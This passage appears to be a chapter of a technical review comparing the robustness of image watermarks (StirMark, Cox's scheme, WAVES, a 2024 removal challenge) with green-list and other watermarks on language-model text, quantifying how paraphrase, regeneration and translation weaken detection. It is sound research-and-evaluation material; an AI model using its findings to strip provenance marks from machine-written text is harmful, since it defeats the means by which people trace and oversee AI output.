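If the evidence grew in proportion to the number of marked coefficients, the score would grow with the square root of that number. Raising the score from 3.74 to 5 would then take about 1,800 equally good coefficients, or 1,000 × (5 / 3.74)². If chance had moved the 3.74 by up to 1 in either direction, the number needed could be from about 1,100 to 3,300.

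The 800 extra coefficients would be less useful than the 1,000 the design already uses. Those 1,000 are the largest, so the next 800 are smaller and carry a fainter mark. Many of them also belong to finer wave patterns, which a displacement disturbs more. A shift of 10 pixels moves a pattern that repeats every 200 pixels by only a twentieth of a cycle, but it moves one that repeats every 20 pixels by half a cycle, which turns its peaks into troughs. If the 800 extra coefficients contributed only noise of the same size, the score would fall to about 2.8.

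More evidence has to come from other images. Two pictures that carried the same watermark and each scored 3.74 would have a combined score of about 5.3, so an owner who suspected someone of taking a whole collection could gather stronger evidence than one with a single photograph. A longer text adds evidence in much the same way, provided that its later sentences carry the watermark as strongly as the earlier ones.

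### Moved pixels and changed pixels

Compression changes pixel values, whereas geometric distortion moves the pixels. Petitcolas and Anderson (1998) tested six products in *Weaknesses of copyright marking systems* and found that a mark can withstand one and fail completely under the other. They marked five pictures with each product, as strongly as they could without obvious damage, and applied 42 transformations to each picture. The scores run from 0 to 20.

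| Product | JPEG | Scaling | Rotation and cropping | Mirror image | StirMark 1.0 | StirMark 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digimarc | 11.2 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| SureSign | 14.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| EikonaMark | 18.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JK_PGS | 9.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Giovanni | 2.4 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SysCoP | 11.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EikonaMark had the best score for compression but scored zero when the picture was resized. Giovanni had by far the worst score for compression but did fairly well on scaling. Mirroring is the purest geometric change, since it preserves every pixel value and changes only the arrangement. Four of the six products failed on every mirrored picture, even though a detector could handle mirroring by checking each picture in both orientations.

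The table also shows that the statement that marks survived single operations and fell to combinations was true only of Digimarc and SureSign. The other four failed under at least one operation that any photo editor performs. Kuhn wrote on his page that StirMark could more or less reliably defeat every tool he and his colleagues had found, especially with compression afterwards, yet Digimarc and SureSign kept their marks in four pictures out of five under version 1.0. Version 2.2, with its bending, defeated all six every time. Petitcolas and Anderson describe it as most effective when compression follows the distortion, so compression as well as displacement may have contributed to the zeros in the last column.

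In *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* (2001), Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues distinguished removal attacks from geometric attacks. After a removal attack, no processing could recover the mark, however much computation it used. A geometric attack leaves the mark in the picture but disrupts the detector's synchronisation with it. The detector could read the mark again if it regained perfect synchronisation, though the search might take too long to be practical. The researchers considered rotation, scaling and other distortions that treat the whole picture alike "more or less a solved issue" because of special synchronisation techniques. Local bending still defeated most commercial tools, although some newer methods resisted it.

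They also explain why Cox's design did so well against noise and compression. An attacker can treat the watermark as noise, estimate it statistically and subtract the estimate. Under simple assumptions about pictures, the mark that is hardest to estimate spreads its power across frequencies in the same proportions as the picture does. To remove that mark completely, this attacker has to do damage as large as the picture itself. Cox's rule comes close to this ideal on the coefficients it marks, since it changes each one in proportion to its size. The result applies to an attacker who filters the picture and adds noise, and does not cover one who moves the pixels.

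### A common benchmark

In the 1990s each research group chose its own pictures and attacks to test its own scheme. Kutter and Petitcolas (1999), in *A fair benchmark for image watermarking systems*, complained that this made it impossible to compare schemes. They were particularly concerned about mark strength, because almost any scheme will look robust if the designer increases the strength until the mark is visible. Few papers of the time reported how much the marking had altered the picture.

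In their procedure, the tester embeds the strongest watermark that keeps the picture's quality rating at 4 or better on a five-point scale, where 4 means that viewers can see the change but don't find it annoying. The rating comes from a model of human vision, because they found that simple averages of pixel error matched poorly with what people see. StirMark then applies a fixed list of attacks, including compression, filtering, cropping, rotation and random bending. Each successful detection earns one point. The tester averages the points within each type of attack to get a score out of 20, then averages those scores to get the final one.

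An average score can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Digimarc's ten scores in the 1998 results average 15.4 out of 20, although StirMark 2.2 defeated it on every picture. Those ten scores include filtering and other operations left out of the table above. Kutter and Petitcolas gave every attack type equal weight in this first version of the benchmark. They also recommended plotting true positives against false positives, but the benchmark score does not fix a false positive rate.

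For schemes that carry a message, the benchmark requires the detector to recover all 80 bits, which is much harder than deciding whether a mark is present. If Cox's 1,000 coefficients had to carry 80 separate bits, each bit would have about 12 coefficients. At the level of damage implied by a score of 21.08, with no error correction, the detector would read each bit correctly about 99 per cent of the time but get all 80 right slightly under half the time. A green-list detector only has to detect whether a mark is present, so an image product's failure to return its message is weaker evidence about text watermarks than a detector's failure to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.

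Petitcolas and Anderson (1999), in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*, applied a version of the procedure to six pictures. They controlled quality by limiting pixel error to a typical change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255, but conceded that pixel error was probably the worst measure for the systems they tested. Digimarc's newer software recovered its mark after 95 per cent of the rotations with cropping and 65 per cent of the JPEG compressions. For a research tool from the University of Geneva, the figures were 74 and 52 per cent. Under random bending, Digimarc's mark survived in 17 per cent of trials, which would be one picture out of six, and the Geneva tool's mark in none. SureSign, which they had to run at its default strength, also failed every bending test, although its mark survived 87 per cent of the compressions.

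Between the two sets of results, designers learned to handle rotation but not bending. A detector can search for or estimate the one unknown angle of a rotation, but bending moves each region differently, so no single correction can undo it. Petitcolas and Anderson concluded that the real problem was recognising marks afterwards rather than inserting them.

### Learned watermarks and regeneration

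By 2018 designers were training neural networks to insert and read image marks, and attackers later gained neural networks that can redraw a picture. An, Ding and colleagues built a benchmark around both developments in *WAVES* (2024). They did so because existing papers used inconsistent attacks and quality measures, much the same reason Kutter and Petitcolas had given 25 years earlier. In late 2025, the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* described *WAVES* as the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. The survey also recommends MarkDiffusion, an open-source toolkit that measures detectability, picture quality and robustness for marks in diffusion models.

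A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Many such models work on a compact code instead of pixels, and a decoder network turns the finished code into a picture. The three watermarks in *WAVES* are added at different stages. Tree-Ring puts a pattern into the starting noise, and its detector runs the process backwards to look for the pattern. Stable Signature alters the decoder so that every picture it produces carries a fixed string of bits. StegaStamp uses a separate network to mark a finished picture, and its designers trained that network on simulated distortions so that the mark would survive being printed and photographed.

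Regeneration means having a generative model redraw an image so that it looks nearly the same but has new pixel values. The researchers did this with a diffusion model, which adds some noise to the marked picture and then removes it, and with variational autoencoders, or VAEs, which compress the picture into a code and rebuild it. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues described a precursor in 2001, noting that denoising could remove a mark and improve the picture at the same time. A diffusion model captures far more about what pictures look like than their statistical formulas did.

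*WAVES* covers 26 attacks on 5,000 pictures from each of three collections. The researchers fixed the false positive rate at 0.1 per cent and measured the true positive rate at several strengths of each attack. They combined eight quality measures into one damage scale, on which 0.1 is mild and 0.9 is severe compared with the other attacks. The table gives the true positive rate in per cent, averaged over the strengths.

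| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Damage to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 92.9 | 79.3 | 99.8 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Rotation | 37.5 | 59.4 | 35.7 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Cropping and resizing | 33.2 | 99.5 | 54.0 | 0.45–0.46 |
| One VAE redraw | 83.2 | 51.6 | 100.0 | 0.34–0.35 |
| One diffusion redraw | 61.2 | 0.1 | 94.3 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Four diffusion redraws | 44.3 | 0.0 | 90.9 | 0.44–0.48 |

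Geometric distortion still makes image watermarks harder to detect. All three marks withstood compression better than rotation, unlike the better products of 1999, and StegaStamp lost almost two-thirds of its detections to rotation. The averages combine mild and severe settings, so they don't show how small a rotation can defeat a mark. The damage scale also overstates how much rotation harms a picture, because several of its eight measures compare pictures pixel by pixel, and a rotated photograph scores badly on them even if it looks fine to a viewer. None of the 26 attacks uses the kind of local bending that defeated every product in 1998, so the tests can't show whether learned marks survive it.

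After one diffusion redraw, the Stable Signature detector flagged 0.1 per cent of marked pictures, at a threshold where it also flags 0.1 per cent of unmarked ones. This result differs in kind from Cox's 3.74, because the detector found no sign of the mark. Collecting more pictures would not help the owner unless a better detector could find evidence that this one misses. Because the 0.1 per cent is an average over all redraw strengths, even the gentlest redraw must have defeated the detector almost completely.

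An, Ding and colleagues attribute this to where the mark is added. Stable Signature's mark comes from its own modified decoder, and regeneration passes the image through a different decoder, which produces the same scene without the mark. Tree-Ring puts its pattern in the starting noise, and the pattern partly survives regeneration. Earlier work had judged Tree-Ring robust to such attacks, but these tests did not support that. StegaStamp lost only about 6 per cent of its detections. This robustness may come with lower image quality, since its designers found that the mark could leave visible traces.

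Tree-Ring also had a weakness that the others lacked. The researchers used the same public encoder that Tree-Ring's detector relies on to compute tiny changes designed to disturb a picture's compact code. These changes cut Tree-Ring's average true positive rate to 44.8 per cent and damaged the picture less than a single redraw did, while Stable Signature and StegaStamp stayed above 99 per cent. So the failure of one image watermark is a poor guide even to whether another will fail, unless one knows where each mark sits and what its detector depends on.

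### Attackers who know the design

The attackers in *WAVES* did not know which watermarking algorithm they faced. In "Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, some entrants did. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes the competition's two tracks, each with 300 marked pictures. Entrants in the "beige-box" track knew the algorithm but not its parameters, which is close to the assumption Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers. Those in the "black-box" track knew nothing about the watermark. The organisers used 10,000 unmarked pictures to set each detector's threshold at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and scored entrants on the share of marks still detectable and the quality of the pictures.

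StegaStamp, the strongest of the three marks in *WAVES*, could still be removed. The winning team built a VAE-based removal method specifically for it, starting from a data set they had generated. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that another team, which finished fifth among 65 participants, removed the mark from all 150 of its test pictures with a quality loss of only 0.130 on the competition's scale. In *WAVES*, by contrast, StegaStamp remained detectable in 90.9 per cent of pictures after four successive redraws by a general-purpose diffusion model.

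*WAVES* shows what happens when someone applies a ready-made tool to a picture, which is the more common situation, while the competition shows what a motivated specialist can do against a known design. A watermark may be good enough against the ready-made tool and useless against the specialist. Likewise, a text watermark may be good enough against a student with an ordinary paraphrasing program but useless against an engineer who has studied it.

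### Regeneration and paraphrase

Regeneration resembles paraphrase more closely than any StirMark attack does. StirMark moves the marked material but keeps it, whereas a regenerating model replaces the pixels with other plausible ones, just as a paraphraser replaces the words that carried the mark with other acceptable words. In both cases a second generative model can make the replacements, and the result can look or read as well as the original.

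The registration test separates them in the same way. A regenerated picture already lines up with its original because the model leaves every object about where it was, so registration has little to correct. Similarly, alignment cannot restore marked words that a paraphraser has removed.

Stable Signature is the closest of these image designs to a green-list watermark in this respect. Both add the mark in the final step that turns the model's internal computation into output, which is decoding for an image and drawing the next token for text. Anyone who repeats that step with an unmarked model gets similar content without the mark. By this reasoning, a text watermark should last longer if it depends on something the rewriting model has to copy, as Tree-Ring lasts longer because it depends on the noise from which the whole picture develops.

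The analogy is less exact about how much of the watermark an attack removes. Regeneration recomputes every pixel, and one pass was enough to erase Stable Signature. A paraphraser usually keeps some of the original phrases, so paraphrase probably leaves a faint signal that could be detected in a longer text. That is closer to StirMark's effect on Cox's score than to regeneration's effect on Stable Signature.

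Regeneration attacks are also too recent to serve as the historical precedent that the comparison with the 1990s seems to offer. The ones that *WAVES* builds on date from 2023, the same year Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the green-list watermark. Someone who predicted in 1999 that text watermarks would fail under rewording would have based that prediction on attacks that displaced pixels.

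Displacement is still somewhat relevant to text, because paraphrasers change the order and number of words as well as the wording. Regenerating a picture preserves its layout, but paraphrasing a paragraph may move its last clause to the start. If the watermark uses a wide context, such reordering can make it undetectable in some of the surviving words.

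## What paraphrase tests on text watermarks found

A paraphraser without the key erases a green-list watermark completely only if no short run of the original tokens survives. Paraphrasers rarely remove every such run, so how much the watermark weakens depends on how much of the original wording they reuse and on the watermark's context width.

### How much of the mark survives

With a context width of h, a green token still counts as evidence only if a run of h + 1 tokens survives. If each token survives independently with probability s, a share s^(h+1) of the evidence remains. The z-score of a text of the same length falls by the same factor, so the detector needs 1/s^(2(h+1)) times as many tokens to reach a given threshold.

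In the earlier example, 140 of 200 tokens survived, and the z-score fell from 11.4 to 5.6 with a context width of 1 and to 1.9 with a width of 4. The score fell further with a width of 4 because that width relies on runs of five tokens, and only 17 per cent of those survive when 70 per cent of tokens do. A width of 1 relies on pairs, and 49 per cent of those survive. A text four times as long would double the score for a width of 4 to about 3.8, just short of a threshold of 4. The table extends the example to other survival rates, for a watermark that needed about 25 tokens to be detected before rewording.

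| Tokens that survive | Score, width 1 | Score, width 4 | Tokens needed, width 1 | Tokens needed, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.3 | 6.7 | 37 | 70 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 1.9 | 100 | 870 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 0.4 | 390 | 25,000 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3,000 | 4 million |

When half the tokens survive paraphrasing, a detector with a context width of 1 needs a page of text, while one with a width of 4 needs text the length of a novella. The same paraphrase can therefore defeat one green-list watermark and leave another detectable.

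Real paraphrasers do not replace tokens independently of each other, so the table underestimates the score when whole phrases survive. If the 140 surviving tokens form 14 unbroken runs of 10, each run contains 9 intact pairs and 6 intact runs of five, and the scores are 7.2 and 4.8 instead of 5.6 and 1.9. A writer who changed every second word would keep half the tokens but no pairs, and the score would drop to chance at either width. The formula also treats every surviving token as equally useful, although the names and set phrases most likely to survive carried little of the mark from the start, so the table overestimates how much of the mark they carry.

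### The reliability study of 2023

Kirchenbauer and colleagues watermarked news-like text from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using their standard settings. They paraphrased it with GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and with Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter model built for paraphrasing. Dipper's settings range from barely noticeable changes to text almost unrelated to the original, and the researchers chose a moderate one. Each of their AUC figures is based on more than 500 watermarked texts and more than 500 human-written ones.

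The AUC was above 0.999 before rewording, and rewording lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 at about 200 tokens. When the originals had 600 tokens, the AUC stayed above 0.9, although Dipper shortened the texts to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5 to about 300. Shortening alone weakens detection, since cutting a text from 600 tokens to 300 lowers its z-score by 29 per cent even if the remaining tokens carry the mark as strongly as before. The researchers tried five prompts and could not stop GPT-3.5 from summarising long passages. One prompt told it to avoid the original's two-word sequences, which in theory is the right way to attack a watermark with a context width of 1, but this prompt was not among the more effective ones.

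They also varied the context width. Under GPT-3.5 paraphrase, narrow contexts kept the most signal, and wide contexts lost much more when all their tokens helped determine the green list. Their compromise, a wide context in which only one token determines the green list, retained the signal well. The survival calculation gives a similar ordering. If 60 of the 200 tokens change at random, the compromise with a width of 4 scores about 4.7, even allowing for new tokens that become the deciding one, compared with 5.6 for a width of 1 and 1.9 for a full context of four. The compromise made the marked prose somewhat more repetitive.

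The kind of text also mattered. Watermarks in computer code were the weakest before paraphrasing and the hardest to detect afterwards. After paraphrasing, watermarks in medical and legal texts were about as detectable as those in news.

Human writers removed more of the watermark than either model. Fourteen graduate students with writing experience tried to erase it while keeping the meaning and length of each passage, and they competed for three $100 gift certificates. On average, the detector needed about 800 tokens to identify their work at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It needed about 250 tokens for two of the writers, while another, a strong paraphraser, had not submitted enough text for detection.

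The study's length formula shows how faint the remaining signal was. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 (a z-score of about 4.27), the detector needs about 55 / ε² tokens, where ε is the fractional increase in green tokens over chance. For 800 tokens, ε is 0.26, which means that between 31 and 32 per cent of tokens were green, compared with 25 per cent in unmarked text.

The 800 tokens came from several passages by the same writer, because the model was asked for only 200 to 300 words per answer. A single 250-token passage with the same share of green tokens would score about 2.4, as would roughly one in a hundred unmarked texts by chance. A teacher with one short answer therefore could not be confident that it was watermarked, though an investigator with a writer's whole output could be.

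The conditions also favoured the detector. The researchers used a bias of 4 instead of 2 and kept only passages with a z-score above 9, which in a 200-token passage means that more than about 53 per cent of the tokens are green. This was reasonable because it is hard to measure how much of a mark a writer removes if the mark is weak to begin with. But the stronger bias also made the answers less appealing. In a separate comparison of marked and unmarked answers, people preferred the unmarked one in 109 of 177 cases.

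### Why other researchers concluded the opposite

Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, who built Dipper, concluded the same year that paraphrase evades detectors of AI-written text. They recommended that companies keep a database of their models' output and search it for passages similar to a suspect text. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues argued that a paraphraser can, in principle, remove a watermark by sampling from all texts with the same content.

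The evidence from Kirchenbauer and colleagues conflicts less with these conclusions than their own conclusions seem to. In their comparison, the database search matched or beat the watermark against both paraphrasing models. The watermark did better when a short marked extract sat inside a longer human-written document. They replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that nobody had demonstrated such an ideal paraphraser, and that even ChatGPT had left a detectable signal when it paraphrased text from a weaker model. That reply was based on the paraphrasers of 2023, and a better one could overturn it.

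Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of threshold. If the scores of reworded watermarked texts and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a true positive rate of about 20 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and of about 5 per cent at 0.1 per cent. One researcher could therefore report that the watermark remains detectable, and another, using the same detector, that paraphrase defeats it at least four times out of five.

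Text length affects the detection rate as much as the threshold does. Under the same assumptions, quadrupling the text doubles the distance between the two curves and raises the true positive rate from 20 to about 73 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The strength of the rewording also matters. Studies may use "paraphrase" for different attacks, such as a moderate Dipper setting, an aggressive one, or repeated passes through a paraphraser.

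### Tests with newer models

The optimistic reading of the 2023 study depends on longer texts making up for the signal that paraphrase removes. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less signal left to accumulate. It presents a green-list watermark that lets an organisation check a text without showing it to the company that holds the key. The paper compares this watermark with other schemes on answers from Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, using 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts. GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna did the paraphrasing, with the prompt from the 2023 study.

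At a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent, the watermark's true positive rate stayed below 10 per cent with context widths of 1, 2 and 4, whichever model paraphrased the text. Paraphrased text was easiest to distinguish from unmarked text at a width of 1 and almost indistinguishable from it at a width of 4, as the survival calculation predicts. When a program instead replaced 30 per cent of the eligible words with synonyms, the default version, with a width of 2, still had a true positive rate above 85 per cent on longer texts.

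By a rough calculation, the paraphrasers removed at least five-sixths of the watermark signal. The default version had detected more than 99 per cent of unaltered texts with 300 distinct token sequences at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which suggests an average z-score of at least 6.6. After paraphrasing, the true positive rate was below 10 per cent at the looser threshold, which suggests an average of about 1 or less. If the version with a width of 1 started out equally strong, the survival formula implies that no more than about 40 per cent of the tokens survived. A detector that could align the paraphrase with the original wording could count all of those tokens instead of only the 16 per cent in intact pairs, raising its average score to about 2.6. By this estimate, replaced words account for most of the lost signal, but lost synchronisation still pushes many of the texts below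 the threshold.

Luan and colleagues also tested the original green-list design with the same green fraction and bias as in 2023. After GPT-3.5 paraphrase, its AUC stayed below 0.8. In the earlier study, with texts of comparable length, it was above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. Luan and colleagues do not claim to know why their result was lower. The marked model and the questions were different, and GPT-3.5 may have changed between the two studies. Watermarks also tend to be weaker in text from instruction-tuned models. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned for conversation, gave lower z-scores than LLaMA on every kind of text they tried.

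More text did not help every detector. UPV, one of the schemes that Luan and colleagues tested, uses a neural network to judge the whole text instead of counting green tokens. After GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the texts, UPV's true positive rate peaked on short texts and approached zero as the texts grew longer. The length formula applies only to detectors that add up evidence as the formula assumes.

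A small model can do the rewording. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, August 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, which can run on a good home computer. The paper watermarked mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. It did this by training a few secret experts to favour a fixed green list of tokens. The detector runs a suspect text through the marked model, finds where those experts were active, and checks whether green tokens follow more often than they should.

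At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, paraphrase lowered the true positive rate from 95.3 to 34.9 per cent for the OLMoE model and from 91.6 to 57.0 per cent for a DeepSeek model. The detector flagged at most 1.1 per cent of paraphrased unmarked texts, so the threshold remained valid after rewording. This detector needs synchronisation, which a fixed green list normally does not. Paraphrase can send tokens to different experts, and the detector then checks for the mark in the wrong places, even if some green tokens survive.

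The two marks were about equally detectable before the attack. Both remained afterwards, but one was detected far more often. If the scores vary as much as those of unmarked texts, two to three and a half times as much text would bring detection back to 90 per cent. By the same calculation, the scheme of Luan and colleagues would need at least twelve times as much.

A third study from 2026, *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues), measured how repeated rewording affects watermarks that a model adds because its prompt asks for them. The prompt may list tokens to favour, name thirteen letters that words should preferably begin with, or give a string of letters for the first letters of successive sentences to spell out. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to follow such instructions and then altered its answers.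 The table gives the AUC.

| Alteration | Favoured tokens | Favoured initials | Sentence acrostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| One paraphrase | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| Two paraphrases | 0.911 | 0.962 | 0.850 |
| Three paraphrases | 0.853 | 0.872 | 0.796 |
| Translation to French and back | 0.932 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| Summary, then expansion | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.597 |

The first paraphrase did most of the damage, and two more added comparatively little. For two of the watermarks, the AUC rose after the second round. A paraphraser that doesn't know the secret list can't restore the watermark, so the rise probably comes from chance differences between runs, and gaps of a few hundredths elsewhere in the table may also be due to chance.

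Summarising the text and then expanding it weakened the acrostic watermark most, which depends on the number and order of sentences. Its detector tolerates extra sentences by looking for the longest sequence of matching letters, but summarising merges sentences and expanding divides the content differently. The watermarks that favour certain tokens or initials don't depend on order and were weakened less.

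The AUC again makes detection look better than it was. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector missed about 6 per cent of answers with favoured tokens before they were altered and 55 per cent after an ordinary paraphrase. It also missed 37 per cent of the paraphrased answers with favoured initials and 39 per cent of the paraphrased acrostics. The paraphrases hardly harmed the answers, with a language model rating how well they preserved the content at more than 4.9 out of 5 on average.

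Some recent results are better. *DualGuard* (2025) reports an AUC above 0.95 for its own scheme, both after GPT-4.1 reworded the text and after half the words were replaced with synonyms. It puts the loss in AUC relative to the original green-list design at less than 0.03, which suggests that the older design also did well in the same test. That is hard to reconcile with the AUC below 0.8 that Luan and colleagues found, unless differences in models, texts or lengths explain the gap. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 can also miss half the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, if the scores follow the bell curves described above.

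Watermarks that carry a message are harder to make robust, as they were in images. *StealthInk* (2025) tested several schemes that hide 24 bits in 300 tokens, and paraphrase markedly lowered the share of bits that each detector read correctly. Some designers no longer promise that their watermarks will withstand thorough rewriting. *CORE-BREW* (2026) concedes that aggressive enough rewriting can destroy most token-level watermarks, including its own, and aims instead to withstand moderate edits.

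### Translation

Translation comes closer than paraphrase to replacing all the tokens that carry the watermark. A German version of an English text shares little with it beyond names, numbers and a few loanwords, so a detector that counts English green tokens has almost no tokens to count. If a German token is on a green list, it is there by chance, because the list depends on neighbouring German tokens that the marked model never chose.

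Translating a text into another language and back weakens a watermark less than paraphrasing does, because the translator often returns to the original English word. Liu and colleagues found that a round trip through French lowered the AUC of their three marks by 0.02 to 0.06, whereas a single paraphrase lowered it by 0.10 to 0.13. The acrostic did especially well, presumably because translators mostly work sentence by sentence and keep the order. *DualGuard* kept its AUC above 0.95 after a round trip through Chinese, which is much less closely related to English than French is.

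A watermark keyed to meaning should have an advantage under translation, which has to preserve meaning. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tested one such watermark at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The true positive rate fell from 99.3 per cent to 55.5 per cent with German translation and 33.7 per cent with French, compared with 43.0 per cent after an English paraphrase. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the true positive rates were 88.2 per cent for German and 72.5 per cent for French. Much of the signal therefore survived both translations, but it was often too weak to meet the stricter threshold.

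### Text benchmarks and StirMark's rules

The image benchmark that Kutter and Petitcolas built on StirMark fixed the attacks and the quality of the marked pictures, but not the false positive rate.

*MarkMyWords* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) follows much the same plan for text. It has a model write 296 book reports, stories and fake news articles of up to 1,024 tokens, then attacks a third of them. The attacks include swapped words, synonyms, typos, paraphrase by GPT-3.5 and by Dipper, and translation through French or Russian and back. A language model grades the texts, so the benchmark can check whether a watermark makes the writing worse and whether an attack removes the watermark without spoiling the text. The robustness score uses the attacks with the best trade-off between removal and quality. Good scores on easy attacks therefore can't offset a serious weakness, as they could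 in the first StirMark benchmark.

In the tests, the green-list design was the easiest to detect when quality had to stay high, needing a median of 60 tokens in one setting. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed half of the marks from the best scheme. Both results use a p-value of 0.02, so the detector should wrongly flag one unmarked text in 50. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a z-score about twice as high, and therefore about four times as much text, or about 260 tokens instead of 60. Paraphrase would also remove more than half of the marks at that threshold.

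WaterBench, another benchmark from the same period, takes the opposite approach to quality. Testers adjust each watermark until its true positive rate is about 95 per cent and then compare how well the marked models perform their tasks, as Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe in *WaterSearch*. This prevents a designer from making a mark look harmless by making it too weak to detect. But Piet and colleagues object that the chosen settings make marks detectable within ten tokens, which they consider possible only with serious harm to the text. They also note that WaterBench does not test resistance to tampering. Equal true positive rates don't guarantee equal false positive rates. In Lin and colleagues' results for one model, two older green-list variants have true positive rates of 94.5 and 97.0 per cent but wrongly flag 0.1 and 3.1 per cent of unmarked texts, respectively.

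MarkLLM is a toolkit for running and visualising many watermarks. Piet and colleagues criticise it for testing each scheme with a single configuration that the user supplies. They instead search hundreds of configurations for the best compromise. A well-designed scheme could look fragile in a single-configuration test if its bias is badly chosen.

Some detectors flag more unmarked texts than their formulas predict, so setting every detector to the same nominal false positive rate does not make a comparison fair. Luan and colleagues ran several detectors on a million unmarked texts at a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000, which should produce about 10 false alarms per detector. The green-list design with a context width of 1 produced exactly 10. A variant with a width of 4 that also uses the candidate token to determine the list produced 136. A fair comparison has to set thresholds on real unmarked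 text, as *WAVES* and the 2024 image competition did with images.

Many researchers still choose their own attacks, as image researchers did before StirMark. *PMark* (2025) uses three paraphrasers, Pegasus, Parrot and GPT-3.5, and reports true positive rates at false positive rates of 1 and 5 per cent. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses three other models, up to nine rounds of rewording and texts of 300 to 1,500 tokens. Readers can't tell from such papers which watermark is stronger, because the choice of paraphraser could affect the results as much as the watermark does.

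Paraphrase attacks on text can also be harder to repeat exactly than StirMark's attacks on images. Anyone with the 1997 program and the same random seed can bend a picture in the same way today, but a hosted language model can change while its name stays the same. Luan and colleagues repeated the 2023 attack with the same prompt and a model called GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they could not establish whether it was the same attack. A paraphraser with downloadable weights, such as Dipper, can be kept unchanged, as StirMark can, which makes later results comparable with earlier ones. But each year it becomes less representative of the rewriting tools that people use.

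## Whether the repairs made for images have worked for text

After StirMark, image engineers tried restoring the alignment, marking features that rotation leaves unchanged, adding hidden reference patterns, and using error-correcting codes. Each repair has a counterpart for text, which works well when an edit disturbs the order or context of the remaining words but much less well when a paraphraser has replaced the words themselves.

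### Searching for the right alignment

An owner who has the original picture can align a distorted copy with it. Any combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing a whole picture is called an affine transformation. Six numbers describe it completely, but describing a bend takes many more. Dugelay and Petitcolas, in *Possible counter-attacks against random geometric distortions*, describe a method that finds small distinctive patches in the original, locates them in the copy, and calculates the six numbers from how the patches have moved.

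Dong, Brankov and colleagues (2005), in *Digital Watermarking Robust to Geometric Distortions*, corrected bending by laying a mesh of triangles over the picture. A program moves the corners of the triangles until the original and the distorted copy match as closely as possible, then reverses the movement. The researchers hid 200 bits in each of two pictures and bent the pictures with StirMark. After correction, the detector could read every bit if the mark was strong enough. The program needed 10 to 20 rounds of about ten seconds each on a computer of the time. The sample is small, but it shows that a mark can survive StirMark's bending and that good alignment with the original can recover it, which the test of Cox's design had left open.

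A blind detector has to search for the distortion instead. In *A Secure Robust Digital Image Watermark*, O'Ruanaidh and Pereira (1998) count four unknowns for a shifted, rotated and resized picture, namely two offsets, an angle and a scale. Trying 100 values of each would take 100 million tests. Dugelay and Petitcolas describe a search for bent pictures that treats small blocks separately, since even a complicated bend looks almost affine within a 10-by-10-pixel block.

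The hypothetical text watermark tied to position, which collapsed when an editor deleted every 20th token, has a real relative. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, use a key that is a long list of entries. The program starts at a random point in the list and uses one entry per token. In the stronger of their two designs, each entry gives every token in the vocabulary a random number between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the smallest value of

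−log(r) / p

where r is the token's random number and p is the probability the model gives it. Tokens with high random numbers tend to win, yet averaged over all possible keys each token comes up exactly as often as the model intended.

The detector slides the text along the key and looks for a stretch where the tokens have unusually high numbers. It can skip a token or a key entry at a fixed penalty. If someone deletes a token, the detector skips one key entry and the remaining tokens match again. Because it aligns the text with the key, it doesn't need the original text, whereas image registration needs the original picture. It runs the same search with random keys for comparison, so trying many alignments doesn't raise the false positive rate.

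At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the mark in at least half of 35-token texts after random edits to 40 to 50 per cent of the tokens. A version that could not skip entries did about as well against replaced tokens but far worse against inserted and deleted ones, as one would expect if alignment corrects only the loss of synchronisation. After translation into French and back, the two versions performed about equally, apparently because whole snippets survived. After translation into Russian and back, only the version that could skip entries still detected the mark reliably, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

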